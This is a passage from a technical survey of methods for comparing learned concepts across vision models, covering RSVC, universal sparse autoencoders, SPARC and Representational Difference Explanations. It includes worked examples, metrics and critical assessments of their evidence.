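Extraction can divide the same information differently in two models, which is a problem for any rule that matches units one by one. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of one model with a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and another with a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally, the combined concept has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each separate concept, although the models represent the same things. The regression in RSVC can add the two separate concepts and recover the combined one exactly. Directly correlating the coefficients usually gave lower scores than the regression, and the researchers use it only for quick comparisons of many layers. In those comparisons, similarity was highest in the early layers, declined with depth and rose slightly at the end.

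Regression can err in the opposite direction, by building a concept from parts when the second model does not have the concept itself. ResNet-50 has a concept for volleyball players with their hands near the net. To approximate it, the regression combined neurons in ResNet-18 that responded to balls in the air, athletes in indoor gyms and close-ups of nets. A medium score can therefore mean that a model has only the parts of a concept. The lasso penalty limits this error by keeping the number of combined neurons small, but no penalty value cleanly separates models that have the concept from models that have only its parts.

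Two matched concepts may also affect their models' outputs differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines concepts from sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. The paper recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, alongside how many point in nearly the same direction. In DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6. If matched concepts can differ in effect when only the autoencoder's seed changes, it is at least as important to compare the effects of concepts matched between different models.

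Computing time limits all these methods as the number of models grows. Comparing two models with 100,000 neurons each requires 10 billion correlations. For mask overlap, the number of combinations multiplies with each additional model, which Kowal and colleagues list among their method's main limitations. RSVC took about 20 hours to compare ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one graphics card. More than half of that time went into estimating importance, which researchers could do once per model. The regressions and their evaluation took about three hours and have to be repeated for every pair. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 162 models form 13,041, for which these repeated steps would take more than four years on the same machine.

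Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models without training a regression for every pair. They decomposed each model separately, then used the image weights to estimate how often each dimension reappeared in the other models.

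## Training one concept dictionary for several models at once

When researchers extract concepts from each model separately, some of the differences they find come from the extraction, for example when one dictionary splits a concept that another keeps whole. A second family of methods removes the matching step by training the dictionaries of all the models together. Each model has its own concept vectors, but all the models share one numbered list of concepts. If concept 12 stands for stripes in SigLIP, training pushes it to stand for stripes in DINOv2 too. A researcher can then compare the two models on an image by looking up the coefficient of concept 12 in each.

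### The universal sparse autoencoder

The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues gives every model its own encoder, which turns activations into coefficients, and its own dictionary, which turns coefficients back into activations. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of image patches and the activations of all *M* models for them.
2. Pick one model *i* at random. Its encoder computes the coefficients and keeps only the *K* largest for each patch.
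3. Use these same coefficients with each model's dictionary to reconstruct that model's activations.
4. Add up the *M* reconstruction errors.
5. Adjust the encoder and dictionary of model *i* to reduce the total, and leave those of the other models unchanged.

With *A*ⱼ for the activations of model *j*, *W*ⱼ for its dictionary and *E*ᵢ for the encoder of the chosen model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert A_j-E_i(A_i)\,W_j\bigr\rVert_F$$

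In the experiments, the researchers used absolute differences instead of squared ones because this improved training and made the concepts easier to interpret. Using one encoder and all the dictionaries at each step is a compromise, because encoding with every model takes too much memory and computation, while training on one random pair of models at a time converges slowly.

The loss pushes the models towards a common numbering of concepts because a coefficient's position determines which concept vector it multiplies. In the invented zebra example, the first model has "stripes" = (2, 0, 1) and "grass" = (0, 1, 1). Suppose a second model has two numbers per activation, with "stripes" = (0, 3) and "grass" = (1, 0). A zebra flank with coefficients of 3 for stripes and 0 for grass has the activation (6, 0, 3) in the first model and (0, 9) in the second. If both dictionaries list stripes first,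 the coefficients (3, 0) reconstruct both activations exactly. If the second dictionary lists grass first, the same coefficients give (3, 0) instead of (0, 9), a squared error of 90.

The loss pushes only the encoders toward alignment. The dictionary of model *i* appears only in the loss term for that model's own activations, so it is never trained on coefficients that another model produced. The remaining terms penalize the encoder of model *i* for producing coefficients that do not work with the other dictionaries. The models take turns, so every encoder gradually adapts to the other models' dictionaries.

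Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE on the final-layer activations of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet's class labels. They used the ImageNet training images and a dictionary of 6,144 concepts, eight times the activation width of 768. To make the activations comparable, they standardized them for each model so that differences in scale would not affect training, dropped the class tokens of DINOv2 and the ViT because SigLIP has none, and resampled DINOv2's patches to match the 16-pixel grid of the other two. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

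### Reconstructing one model from another

The researchers tested the USAE on ImageNet's validation images, measuring reconstruction with the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert A-\hat A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A-\bar A\rVert_F^2}$$

*Â* is the reconstruction and *Ā* the mean activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, 0 means one no better than always predicting the mean, and negative scores are worse than that. Thasarathan and colleagues report these scores for each combination of encoder and dictionary:

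| Model that encodes | SigLIP reconstructed | DINOv2 reconstructed | ViT reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Each model loses some accuracy when it shares a dictionary. Autoencoders trained on a single model reached about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two. Reconstruction averages 0.66 from the model itself and 0.33 from another model.

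Most of the asymmetry in the table reflects how easy each target model is to reconstruct. The ViT's activations reconstruct DINOv2 better (0.45) than DINOv2's activations reconstruct the ViT (0.31), but DINOv2 is also the easiest model to reconstruct from its own activations. Dividing each cross-model score by the target's own score gives values between 0.42 and 0.58 for all six combinations. About half of the explained variance is still lost. The encoding model may lack the information, or it may hold the information in a form that a few active coefficients can't transmit. The scores can't separate these explanations, but an ordinary linear regression from one model's activations to the other's would help.

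The researchers picked eight examples from the 100 concepts that contribute most to reconstruction, including the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, dog faces without the eyes, bolts in metal or rubber, and the faces of animals in a group. A concept for lower jaws responded to animals in ImageNet and also to people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Reconstructing each model from its own coefficients still worked fairly well on new kinds of images. For DINOv2, *R*² was 0.75 on CelebA and 0.69 on close-up textures, while for the ViT it fell from 0.59 to about 0.45 on both.

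### Firing entropy and co-fire proportion

*R*² evaluates the dictionary as a whole, so Thasarathan and colleagues added two universality scores for single concepts. Both are based on the patches where a concept *fires* in a given model, meaning that the model's encoder gives the concept a coefficient above a threshold.

*Firing entropy* measures how evenly a concept's firings are spread over the models. If the concept fires on *n*ᵢ patches in model *i*, then

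$$\mathrm{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{n_i}{n_1+\dots+n_M}$$

where a model with no firings adds nothing to the sum. With three models and equal firing in all of them, each *p* is 1/3 and the score is log 3/log 3 = 1. With equal firing in two models and none in the third, it is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. A concept that fires in only one model scores 0.

*Co-fire proportion* measures whether the models fire on the same patches. It divides the number of patches on which the concept fires in all the models, *c*, by the number on which it fires in model *i*:

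$$\mathrm{CFP}_i=\frac{c}{n_i}$$

Four invented concepts show how the two scores can diverge:

| Concept | Fires in SigLIP | Fires in DINOv2 | Fires in ViT | Fires in all three | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportion (SigLIP, DINOv2, ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
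| D | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 1, 0.13, 1 |

Concepts A and B both have the maximum entropy, but B never fires on the same patch in all three models. It might respond to stripes in one model, grass in another and sky in the third, so equal firing counts don't show that a concept has the same meaning in every model.

In the trained USAE, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts had an entropy close to 1. The distribution had a second peak near 0.6, and few concepts scored below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the second peak as concepts that favour two of the three models. Concept C's entropy of 0.63 fits that interpretation, but concept D, which fires mostly in one model, scores almost the same. Telling these patterns apart would require firing counts for each model.

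The co-fire proportions are lower than one might expect from the entropies. For the 1,000 concepts that contribute most to each model's reconstruction, the mean co-fire proportion was 0.344 in SigLIP, 0.326 in the ViT and 0.266 in DINOv2, so when one of these concepts fires in one model, it fires in both others only about a quarter to a third of the time. This is still far more than chance. If a concept fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, its expected co-fire proportion would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. About 100 concepts had proportions between 0.5 and 0.8.

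Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The co-fire proportion can't establish this because it counts only patches on which all three models fire. A concept that SigLIP and the ViT shared without DINOv2 would lower their proportions. For any single concept, *c* is the same for every model, so DINOv2 can have a lower proportion only if the concept fires on more patches in DINOv2, as concept D does. Measuring co-firing for each pair of models would test the claim more directly.

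### Coordinated activation maximization

With a common numbering, researchers can also apply activation maximization to the same concept in every model. For concept *k* and model *i*, the optimizer looks for the image

$$x_i^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\bigl[E_i(f_i(x))\bigr]_k-\lambda R(x)$$

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the model's activation for image *x*, *R* penalizes unnatural images and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Thasarathan and colleagues call this *coordinated activation maximization*. Only the concept number is coordinated, since each image comes from its own optimization. To keep the images from turning into noise, the procedure fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and changes only how the frequencies line up.

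The pictures for concepts such as curves, crosses, round objects and keypads look recognizably similar across the three models, but they also suggest differences. DINOv2's pictures show simple shapes and textures at a larger scale, and heatmaps on real photographs also show it responding most strongly to large curves. For a concept that the researchers named "brown grass" from its heatmaps, some models' pictures also contain birds. Birds may therefore contribute to the concept, which was not clear from the heatmaps alone.

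Pictures like these are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them. An optimizer will produce some image for any concept number in any model, whether or not the models share the concept. The image also shows what drives the coefficient to an extreme, which may differ from what usually activates it. Researchers could test the difference in scale by showing all three models the same curve at several sizes and comparing the coefficients. They could test the role of birds by adding and removing birds in photographs of grass. Neither test would show that a model uses the concept for its output, because the optimization involves only the encoder.

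### SPARC's shared selection of active concepts

In a USAE, each encoder selects its own *K* concepts for a patch. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead selects the same *K* concepts for all models. Each model's encoder scores every concept, and the method adds up the scores across models and keeps the *K* concepts with the highest totals. Each model's coefficients are its own scores for these concepts, with negative scores set to zero.

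Suppose *K* = 1 and DINOv2 scores stripes at 5 and grass at 4, while CLIP scores them at 1 and 4. With separate selection, DINOv2 would keep stripes and CLIP would keep grass. Selection by total score keeps grass for both models, because grass totals 8 and stripes 6. The two codes are then identical, each with a coefficient of 4 for grass, but DINOv2's code omits its highest-scoring concept.

The second component is a cross-reconstruction loss. Let *e*(*s*, *t*) be the normalized squared error when the dictionary of model *t* reconstructs its activations from the coefficients of model *s*. The loss is then

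$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{s}e(s,s)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}e(s,t)$$

This resembles the USAE loss, but every training step updates all the encoders and dictionaries, so the dictionaries also adapt to coefficients from other models. The number of reconstructions per step grows with the square of the number of models, from 9 for three models to 100 for ten. Training is still fast because the method uses one stored activation per image instead of one per patch. Three models took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card, and ten took about two hours.

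The main experiment used captioned photographs from the Open Images collection and 8,192 concepts, 64 of them active at a time. It combined DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, which processed the captions.

#### Label overlap and retrieval

To measure alignment, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest coefficients for a concept in each model and counted the human-assigned labels on them. They compared the counts from two models with a generalized Jaccard similarity, which sums the smaller of the two counts for each label and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Identical counts score 1, and counts with no label in common score 0.

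If one model's top images have 40 "cat" labels and 10 "sofa" labels, and the other's have 30 and 20, the score is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20) = 0.67. SPARC averaged 0.80, and a USAE trained on the same data averaged 0.22.

The researchers also removed each component of SPARC in turn. The table shows the label overlap and the results of a retrieval test. In this test, they compared CLIP's coefficients for a photograph with DINOv2's coefficients for all the photographs, and counted how often the closest match was the same photograph.

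| Selection of active concepts | Cross-reconstruction loss | Label overlap | Correct image first, CLIP to DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 | 35.2% |
| Joint | No | 0.73 | 7.8% |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 36.6% |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the gain in label overlap comes from joint selection, but nearly all of the success in retrieval comes from the cross-reconstruction loss. With that loss, retrieval worked slightly better when the models chose their concepts separately. On a second dataset, MS-COCO, however, joint selection raised the retrieval success rate from 69.4% to 76.2%.

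Part of the label overlap follows from the selection rule. Only 64 of the 8,192 concepts are active at a time, so an average concept is available on about 1% of images, and these images are the same for every model. Each model's top 50 images therefore come from the same small pool, whatever the models represent. If a concept were available on 60 images, two models' top 50 would share at least 40 images.

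The same issue affects SPARC's reconstruction scores. The mean *R*² was 0.69 for reconstruction from a model's own coefficients and 0.51 for reconstruction from another model's. But as the paper defines them, each model's coefficients depend on a selection that all the models, including the target, contribute to. The 0.51 therefore overstates how well the source model alone predicts the target.

#### How strong the comparison with USAE is

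The USAE in this comparison reconstructed DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own coefficients with an *R*² of only 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original paper. The two experiments used different versions of DINOv2 and different kinds of activations, but a score this low suggests that the USAE trained poorly here. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues matched its main settings to SPARC's, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues searched for good settings and report that their method becomes sensitive to them as the number of models grows. The gap between 0.80 and 0.22 therefore probably exaggerates SPARC's advantage.

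An independent comparison found a smaller advantage for SPARC. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SPARC and USAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. SPARC had a higher cross-model *R*² than USAE (0.41 compared with 0.20) but was slightly worse at reconstructing a model from itself (0.55 compared with 0.61). They also trained a linear layer on each method's reconstructions to find the same image across models. It succeeded in 91% of cases with USAE and 47% with SPARC, so SPARC's reconstructions seem to lose more of the detail that distinguishes individual images.

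SPARC's results also depend on which models share the dictionary. In a group of three models (DINOv2, a ViT, and Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows), *R*² for Swin was −1.57 even from its own coefficients, much worse than predicting the mean. It rose to 0.58 in a group that also included the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP. DINOv2's *R*² from its own coefficients fell from 0.69 in the group of three to 0.38 in a group of ten image and text encoders.

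#### Searching a vision-only model with text

DINOv2 has no text encoder, but SPARC's common numbering lets researchers compare DINOv2's coefficients for a photograph with CLIP's for a word. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues traced this similarity back to the pixels to mark the named object. On MS-COCO, the mean overlap between the marked region and the object's true outline was 0.143. The same procedure with CLIP's original image and text activations scored 0.157, the USAE scored 0.100, and DETR, a model built for object detection, scored 0.305.

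A vision-only model thus came close to CLIP on a task it was not trained for, although both localized objects poorly. The published failures weaken this result. In a photograph of a bedroom, the queries "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all highlighted the bed and its pillows. The query "grass" highlighted a dog. CLIP's own similarity highlighted the correct regions in these examples. SPARC may often find the most prominent object instead of the one the query names, which would still score well on photographs where the two are the same.

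SPARC's coefficients could also be used to retrieve captions for images and images for captions, but they worked less well than the original activations. On Open Images, coefficients from CLIP's image encoder ranked the right caption first in 3.4% of cases, compared with 9.8% for CLIP's original activations. Many of the other retrieved captions described similar scenes, such as different hotel rooms with two beds.

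### One set of concept vectors for all models

Zhu and Luo object that USAE and SPARC align only the numbering of concepts, since each model still has its own vector for every concept. Their method converts each model's activations to 768 numbers with a fixed random linear map, then passes them all through one encoder. It reconstructs them mainly from one shared dictionary, with smaller contributions from an additional dictionary for each model. The shared dictionary alone reached a mean *R*² of 0.54 on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT.

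A shared dictionary does not guarantee shared concepts. If all three models had identical coefficients for an image, their reconstructions would be identical too. The random maps leave the models' activations pointing in largely unrelated directions. A single reconstruction could explain at most about a third of the variance of three unrelated sets of equal size, so a score of 0.54 requires coefficients that differ between models. With 6,144 entries, the dictionary is large enough to contain one "dog" vector used mainly for the ViT and another used mainly for DINOv2.

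The same concept can also have different directions in image and text activations. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on the image and text activations of models like CLIP. For 65 kinds of object, they compared the direction that best identified the object in images with the one that best identified it in captions. The mean cosine distance was 0.51, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. They also proved that if the directions differ, a simplified autoencoder with enough entries minimizes reconstruction error by giving the image and text versions of a concept separate entries. Forcing both into one entry makes reconstruction worse. USAE and SPARC avoid this particular problem because each model has its own dictionary.

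Zhu and Luo counteract such splitting with a loss term that rewards similar coefficients across models, but it works only partly. In a test with four models and 5,000 images, they took one model's shared reconstruction of an image and searched for the closest reconstruction from another model. The closest one belonged to the same image in about 3% of cases, which is well above the chance rate of 0.02% but much too low to treat the models' codes as interchangeable.

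### Does the training objective create the sharing?

All these methods reward agreement between models, so they could be creating some of the agreement they measure. This can happen in two ways, and the evidence addresses one better than the other.

One limitation is that training favours shared concepts. A concept that three models represent can reduce three terms of the USAE loss, while a concept that only one represents can reduce just one. A dictionary of limited size will therefore contain too many shared concepts, so the proportion of shared concepts in a USAE is not an estimate of the proportion in the models. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards concepts that all the models represent well.

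The other is substitution, which affects what a shared concept means. Suppose DINOv2 represents the corners of box-shaped objects and the ViT does not, but the ViT does represent buildings, which often have such corners. If the ViT's encoder activates the corner concept on buildings, DINOv2's dictionary can reconstruct DINOv2's activations more accurately, which lowers the loss. The concept then fires on many of the same patches in both models and looks shared, although it stands for corners in DINOv2 and buildings in the ViT.

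The reconstruction results rule out the most extreme version of the objection. An encoder can't use information its own model lacks to predict another model's activations on new images, so cross-model scores of 0.25 to 0.45 on validation images show that the models share information. They may still not share concepts, because one model's information about buildings could help predict another's activations for corners.

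Although the joint objective encourages sharing, it does not force every concept into every model. A few concepts, such as those for perspective and depth, fire almost only in DINOv2. A minority of the USAE's concepts closely resemble concepts from autoencoders trained on one model, so these are not artifacts of joint training. The others could be artifacts of the joint objective, or real concepts that the single-model autoencoders missed.

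The researchers also tested portraits and textures, and found patterns of firing entropy and co-firing broadly similar to those on ImageNet. This is moderate evidence against substitution, because close-up textures lack many of the associations between objects and scenes that a substitute would rely on. But the tests used the same encoders, which had already learned those associations on ImageNet, and averages over thousands of concepts could hide many individual substitutes.

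SPARC is more exposed to the objection. It trained a USAE in which 51% of concepts were active for only one or two of the three encoders, and it treats this pattern as a failure of alignment. Some of these concepts may instead reflect real differences between the models. Under SPARC's joint selection, the figure was 0%, because every concept was active for all three encoders or for none. Checking where a concept is active in SPARC therefore can't show that one model lacks it, although the sizes of the coefficients may still differ.

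Experiments on language models suggest that the training rule can have this effect even without SPARC's joint selection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests crosscoders, autoencoders that encode two sets of activations together and reconstruct both, on pairs including two layers of one model and two stages of its training. Crosscoders trained with TopK or a joint sparsity penalty produced no concepts exclusive to either input. A lack of exclusive concepts may therefore reflect the training rule more than the models.

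Researchers could test a USAE directly by using a planted difference, like the pink square that Kondapaneni and colleagues added to bird photographs. They could train the USAE on two models, only one of which had learned to use the square, and check whether the square's concept fires only in that model. Training another USAE with each model's activations taken from a different photograph would show how much co-firing the objective produces by itself. The best test of an individual concept is to separate its proposed meaning from its usual context. If the ViT's corner concept also fires on cardboard boxes but not on round towers, it probably stands for corners.

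## Isolating concepts that only one model has

When researchers extract concepts from each model separately and then match them, the model-specific concepts are those left without a good match. A USAE also finds such concepts only as a by-product, because its training favours shared ones. Other methods look directly for differences between two models. Some compare how the models group the same images, and others reserve part of a joint dictionary for each model.

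### Why ordinary dictionaries hide differences

Two models that perform about equally well tend to produce nearly the same dictionary, because what they have in common explains most of the variation in their activations. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) showed this in *Representational Difference Explanations* with a small convolutional network trained to recognize handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s from MNIST. They compared a checkpoint from the first pass through the training data, with 94% accuracy, to the final checkpoint, with 98%. NMF with three concepts per checkpoint gave almost identical image grids for both, so the grids did not show which digits the earlier checkpoint confuses, as a good explanation of the difference would.

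Both checkpoints had a concept with high coefficients on 5s and lower ones on 3s and 8s. They differed in the lower coefficients, which were smaller in the final checkpoint. To illustrate with invented numbers, a clear 5 might have a coefficient of 9 in both checkpoints, while an untidy 3 has 4 in the earlier checkpoint and 1 in the final one. A grid of the nine images with the highest coefficients would show only clear 5s for both checkpoints.

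Looking up the untidy 3 directly would not help much either, because the viewer would have to mentally combine several concepts, weighting each by its coefficient and knowing each only from its top images. In the experiment, one ordinary-looking 5 was a mixture of a concept for unusual 5s and 8s and another for normal 8s.

K-means clustering also gave indistinguishable grids, and a sparse autoencoder gave misleading ones, in which the weaker checkpoint seemed to separate the digits better. That autoencoder had only three concepts, one for each grid, so its failure is weak evidence against dictionaries with thousands of concepts. A large dictionary might well have a concept for untidy 3s, but someone would have to find it and rule out chance variation in training as its cause.

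### Representational Difference Explanations

The method that Kondapaneni and colleagues propose, RDX, does without a dictionary. It defines a concept as a small set of images that one model places close together and the other does not. It needs one activation per image from each model and works in four steps:

1. For each image, rank all the other images by their distance from it in model *A*, and again in model *B*. Rank 1 is the nearest neighbour.
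2. For each pair of images, calculate how much closer the pair is in *A* than in *B*, giving more weight to pairs that are close in at least one model.
3. Cluster the images so that pairs that are close only in *A* end up together.
4. Show nine images from each cluster as a grid.

Ranks make the two models comparable even if their activations differ in width and scale. But simply subtracting one rank from the other would treat all shifts of equal size alike. Suppose one pair of images has rank 1 in *A* and 101 in *B*, and another has ranks 500 and 600. Both differ by 100, but in the first pair, *B* has separated an image from its nearest neighbour in *A*, while the second pair is far apart in both models. RDX therefore divides the difference by the smaller rank:

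$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A(i,j)-r_B(i,j)}{\min\bigl(r_A(i,j),\,r_B(i,j)\bigr)}\right)$$

Here *r*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of image *j* among the neighbours of image *i*. The function tanh limits the result to values between −1 and 1, and *γ* controls how quickly it approaches those limits. Negative values mean that the pair is closer in *A*. The method then converts each value into an *affinity*, exp(−*βG*), with *β* = 5. With *γ* = 0.1, one of the two values used in the experiments, the two pairs and three others compare as follows:

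| Rank in *A* | Rank in *B* | Difference divided by smaller rank | *G* | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 10 | 110 | −10 | −0.76 | 45 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The pair with ranks 1 and 101 has an affinity more than 130 times that of the pair with ranks 500 and 600. Halving *γ* to 0.05 would leave the first row at −1.00 but weaken the second from −0.76 to −0.46.

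Ranks are not symmetric, since an isolated image's nearest neighbour may have many closer neighbours of its own. RDX therefore averages the affinities of both directions. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the images as a network with affinities as link strengths and divides that network into groups of similar size while cutting as little link strength as possible. To produce five grids, RDX makes six clusters and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that both models group alike. In each remaining cluster, it picks the image with the strongest links to its neighbours and displays them together. Swapping *A* and *B* gives the concepts specific to the other model.

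Two models may hold the same information but give it different weight. To exclude such cases, researchers can first apply a linear map to one model's activations that makes them as similar as possible to the other's, as measured by CKA. When Kondapaneni and colleagues did this for two versions of CLIP, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared from the results because both models could represent it, although one gave it little weight. A difference that remains after alignment is more likely to be fundamental, but several alignments can fit equally well and lead to different grids.

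RDX took 33 seconds on 5,000 images, compared with 630 seconds for the sparse autoencoder. But it has to store a rank for every pair of images, which is 25 million ranks per model for 5,000 images and would be about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

### Recovering known differences

On the two MNIST checkpoints, RDX found groups of similarly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the earlier checkpoint placed close together and the final one separated. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the final checkpoint grouped correctly, but no such 8s. Consistent with this, linear classifiers trained on the two checkpoints' activations agreed on 98% of 8s but only 95% of 3s and 5s.

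The researchers then trained pairs of models to differ in a known way. In one pair, both models saw normal and vertically flipped digits. One model had to give a flipped 6 the same label as a normal 6, while the other had a separate label for it. The first model should therefore mix the two orientations and the second should keep them apart. RDX showed this clearly, finding mixed groups of normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s in the first model and clean groups of 3s, flipped 2s and flipped 5s in the second. Across the MNIST comparisons of this kind, at most two of six grids from NMF or k-means were related to the known difference.

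One test used a model that scores bird photographs on 112 attributes defined by people, such as "spotted wing". The researchers treated the scores as the activation, deleted the spotted-wing score and compared the remaining 111 with the full set. The groups that RDX returned as specific to the full set were mostly birds with spotted wings, while those for the reduced set mixed birds with and without them. A variant of NMF returned groups of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both sets.

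These tests are good evidence that RDX can find a difference too small to show up in a dictionary with a few concepts. But the researchers judged the grids themselves and knew what they had changed. When they deleted the "yellow back" score instead, the shortened version at first seemed to group colourful birds better. A closer look showed that it mixed up yellow-headed birds with black backs and black-headed birds with yellow backs. A user who did not know the answer could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

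### The binary success rate

To compare methods numerically, Kondapaneni and colleagues introduce the *binary success rate* (BSR). For grids that are supposed to show concepts specific to model *A*, it is the share of image pairs that are closer in *A* than in *B*:

$$\mathrm{BSR}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in the grids with } r_A(i,j)<r_B(i,j)}{\text{number of pairs in the grids}}$$

A grid of nine images has 72 pairs, counting each direction separately. If 60 of them have a lower rank in *A*, the BSR is 0.83. Randomly chosen images would score about 0.5. RDX had a higher BSR than NMF, PCA, k-means and the sparse autoencoder in every group of experiments.

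The higher BSR is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mainly confirms that the procedure does what its designers intended. RDX selects images because their ranks are lower in *A* than in *B*, and BSR counts how often this is true of the same images. The other methods analyse one model at a time, without using the other model's distances. The researchers also chose *γ* by its BSR on one comparison from each group, although they advise against optimizing the score directly.

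RDX generally stayed ahead when the researchers calculated BSR from rescaled distances instead of ranks, so its lead does not depend on ranks alone. But a high score doesn't guarantee an informative grid. In one MNIST comparison, two versions of RDX both scored well, but the known difference appeared in all three grids from one version and only one of three from the other.

BSR also lacks a baseline for chance differences between models. RDX always returns the requested number of grids, even if two models differ only by noise. With *γ* = 0.1, a neighbour that moves from rank 1 to rank 31 gives *G* = −0.995, close to the maximum. Among 1,500 photographs, a shift of this size could easily occur between two training runs of the same model. Applying RDX to two such runs would show how convincing the grids look when there is no real difference, but none of the experiments does this.

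### DINO, DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP

The researchers also compared pretrained models whose differences were unknown, using groups of two to four classes that models often confuse. After alignment, they trained linear classifiers on the activations to help interpret the grids.

| Images | Models | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mittens, socks and Christmas stockings | DINO and DINOv2 | 93.3% and 96.5% |
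| Gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys | DINO and DINOv2 | 91.8% and 92.1% |
| Four species of maple | CLIP and fine-tuned CLIP | 75.2% and 79.6% |
| Crows and ravens | CLIP and fine-tuned CLIP | 79.0% and 78.7% |

On the primate images, most of DINOv2's specific concepts grouped images by type of animal, such as tan gibbons, gibbons with white cheeks, and siamangs in varied surroundings. DINO's more often grouped them by setting, such as siamangs lying in grass, distant animals among branches, animals behind fencing, and blurry pictures taken through glass. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may be less biased by the background and better at fine distinctions. But the classifiers differed by only 0.3 percentage points on these images, so the difference in grouping had almost no effect on this task. Photographs of each species in unusual surroundings would test the suggestion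 better.

The fine-tuned CLIP was further trained on iNaturalist, a collection of labelled photographs of plants and animals. On the maples, four of its five specific concepts each contained nine images of a single species, and the fifth contained seven silver maples and two others. CLIP's own concepts usually mixed species. One would expect this difference after training on species labels, but it can't be attributed to iNaturalist alone, because the name of the downloaded model indicates that it was also fine-tuned on ImageNet.

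Only some of these concepts matched a difference in classification. On a grid of nine sugar maples, the fine-tuned model's classifier labelled seven correctly and CLIP's labelled five. On the grid with mostly silver maples, which showed young, bushy trees near rocks and water, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight right and CLIP's got four. But both classifiers did reasonably well on two grids of autumn leaves, which had suggested that CLIP groups maples by colour instead of species. Even where the classifiers differed, the gap was two to four images, which is too few to show that the concept caused the difference.

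For crows and ravens, fine-tuning changed the concepts without improving accuracy. CLIP had a specific concept for footprints in mud, sand or snow. The fine-tuned model had one for large ravens on hillsides and beaches and another for crows near buildings and pavement.

Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that linking such differences to performance needs more work. They also point out that a set of images expresses a gradual property poorly. Roundness, for example, applies to everything from rounded squares to circles, and would be split across several grids. Because RDX compares whole images, a grid also does not show which part of each photograph caused the images to be grouped.

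### Concepts that fire only in DINOv2 or SigLIP

The USAE of Thasarathan and colleagues can also be used to find model-specific concepts. These have low firing entropy, meaning that they fire almost entirely in one model. The researchers give examples from two of their three models.

The concepts that only DINOv2 has concern geometry and depth. Some respond to edges and surfaces that run towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes tilted left or right. Others respond to groups of objects at different distances, ground that slopes uphill, the top faces of boxes and the rims of domes.

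SigLIP's example concepts combine objects with writing. One fires on star shapes and also on the word "star" or some of its letters on signs and bottle caps. Another fires on musical instruments and on printed notes, and a third responds to the letter C. Pictures synthesized to activate these concepts contain both the object and printed text, although the only SigLIP activations used to train the USAE were image activations.

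Thasarathan and colleagues consider these differences a natural result of training. Training on different crops and hidden patches could reward DINOv2 for learning geometry, and training with text could reward SigLIP for connecting a picture of a star with the written word. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models on the same images, with and without a given objective, and check whether the concepts appear or disappear.

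The evidence that SigLIP and the ViT lack the geometric concepts is also incomplete. A concept may not fire in a model either because the model doesn't represent it or because the USAE's encoder for that model never learned to detect it. The training objective makes the second explanation less likely, since an encoder that could detect perspective lines in SigLIP would help to reconstruct DINOv2. But each encoder keeps only a few concepts per patch, so it could drop a weak signal in favor of stronger ones. Training a linear classifier on SigLIP's activations to recognize vanishing points or tilted scenes would test this more directly. RSVC has this more direct kind of evidence for its claim that ViT-S lacks a concept for hands lifting a barbell, because it tested the claim with a regression from ViT-S's activations.

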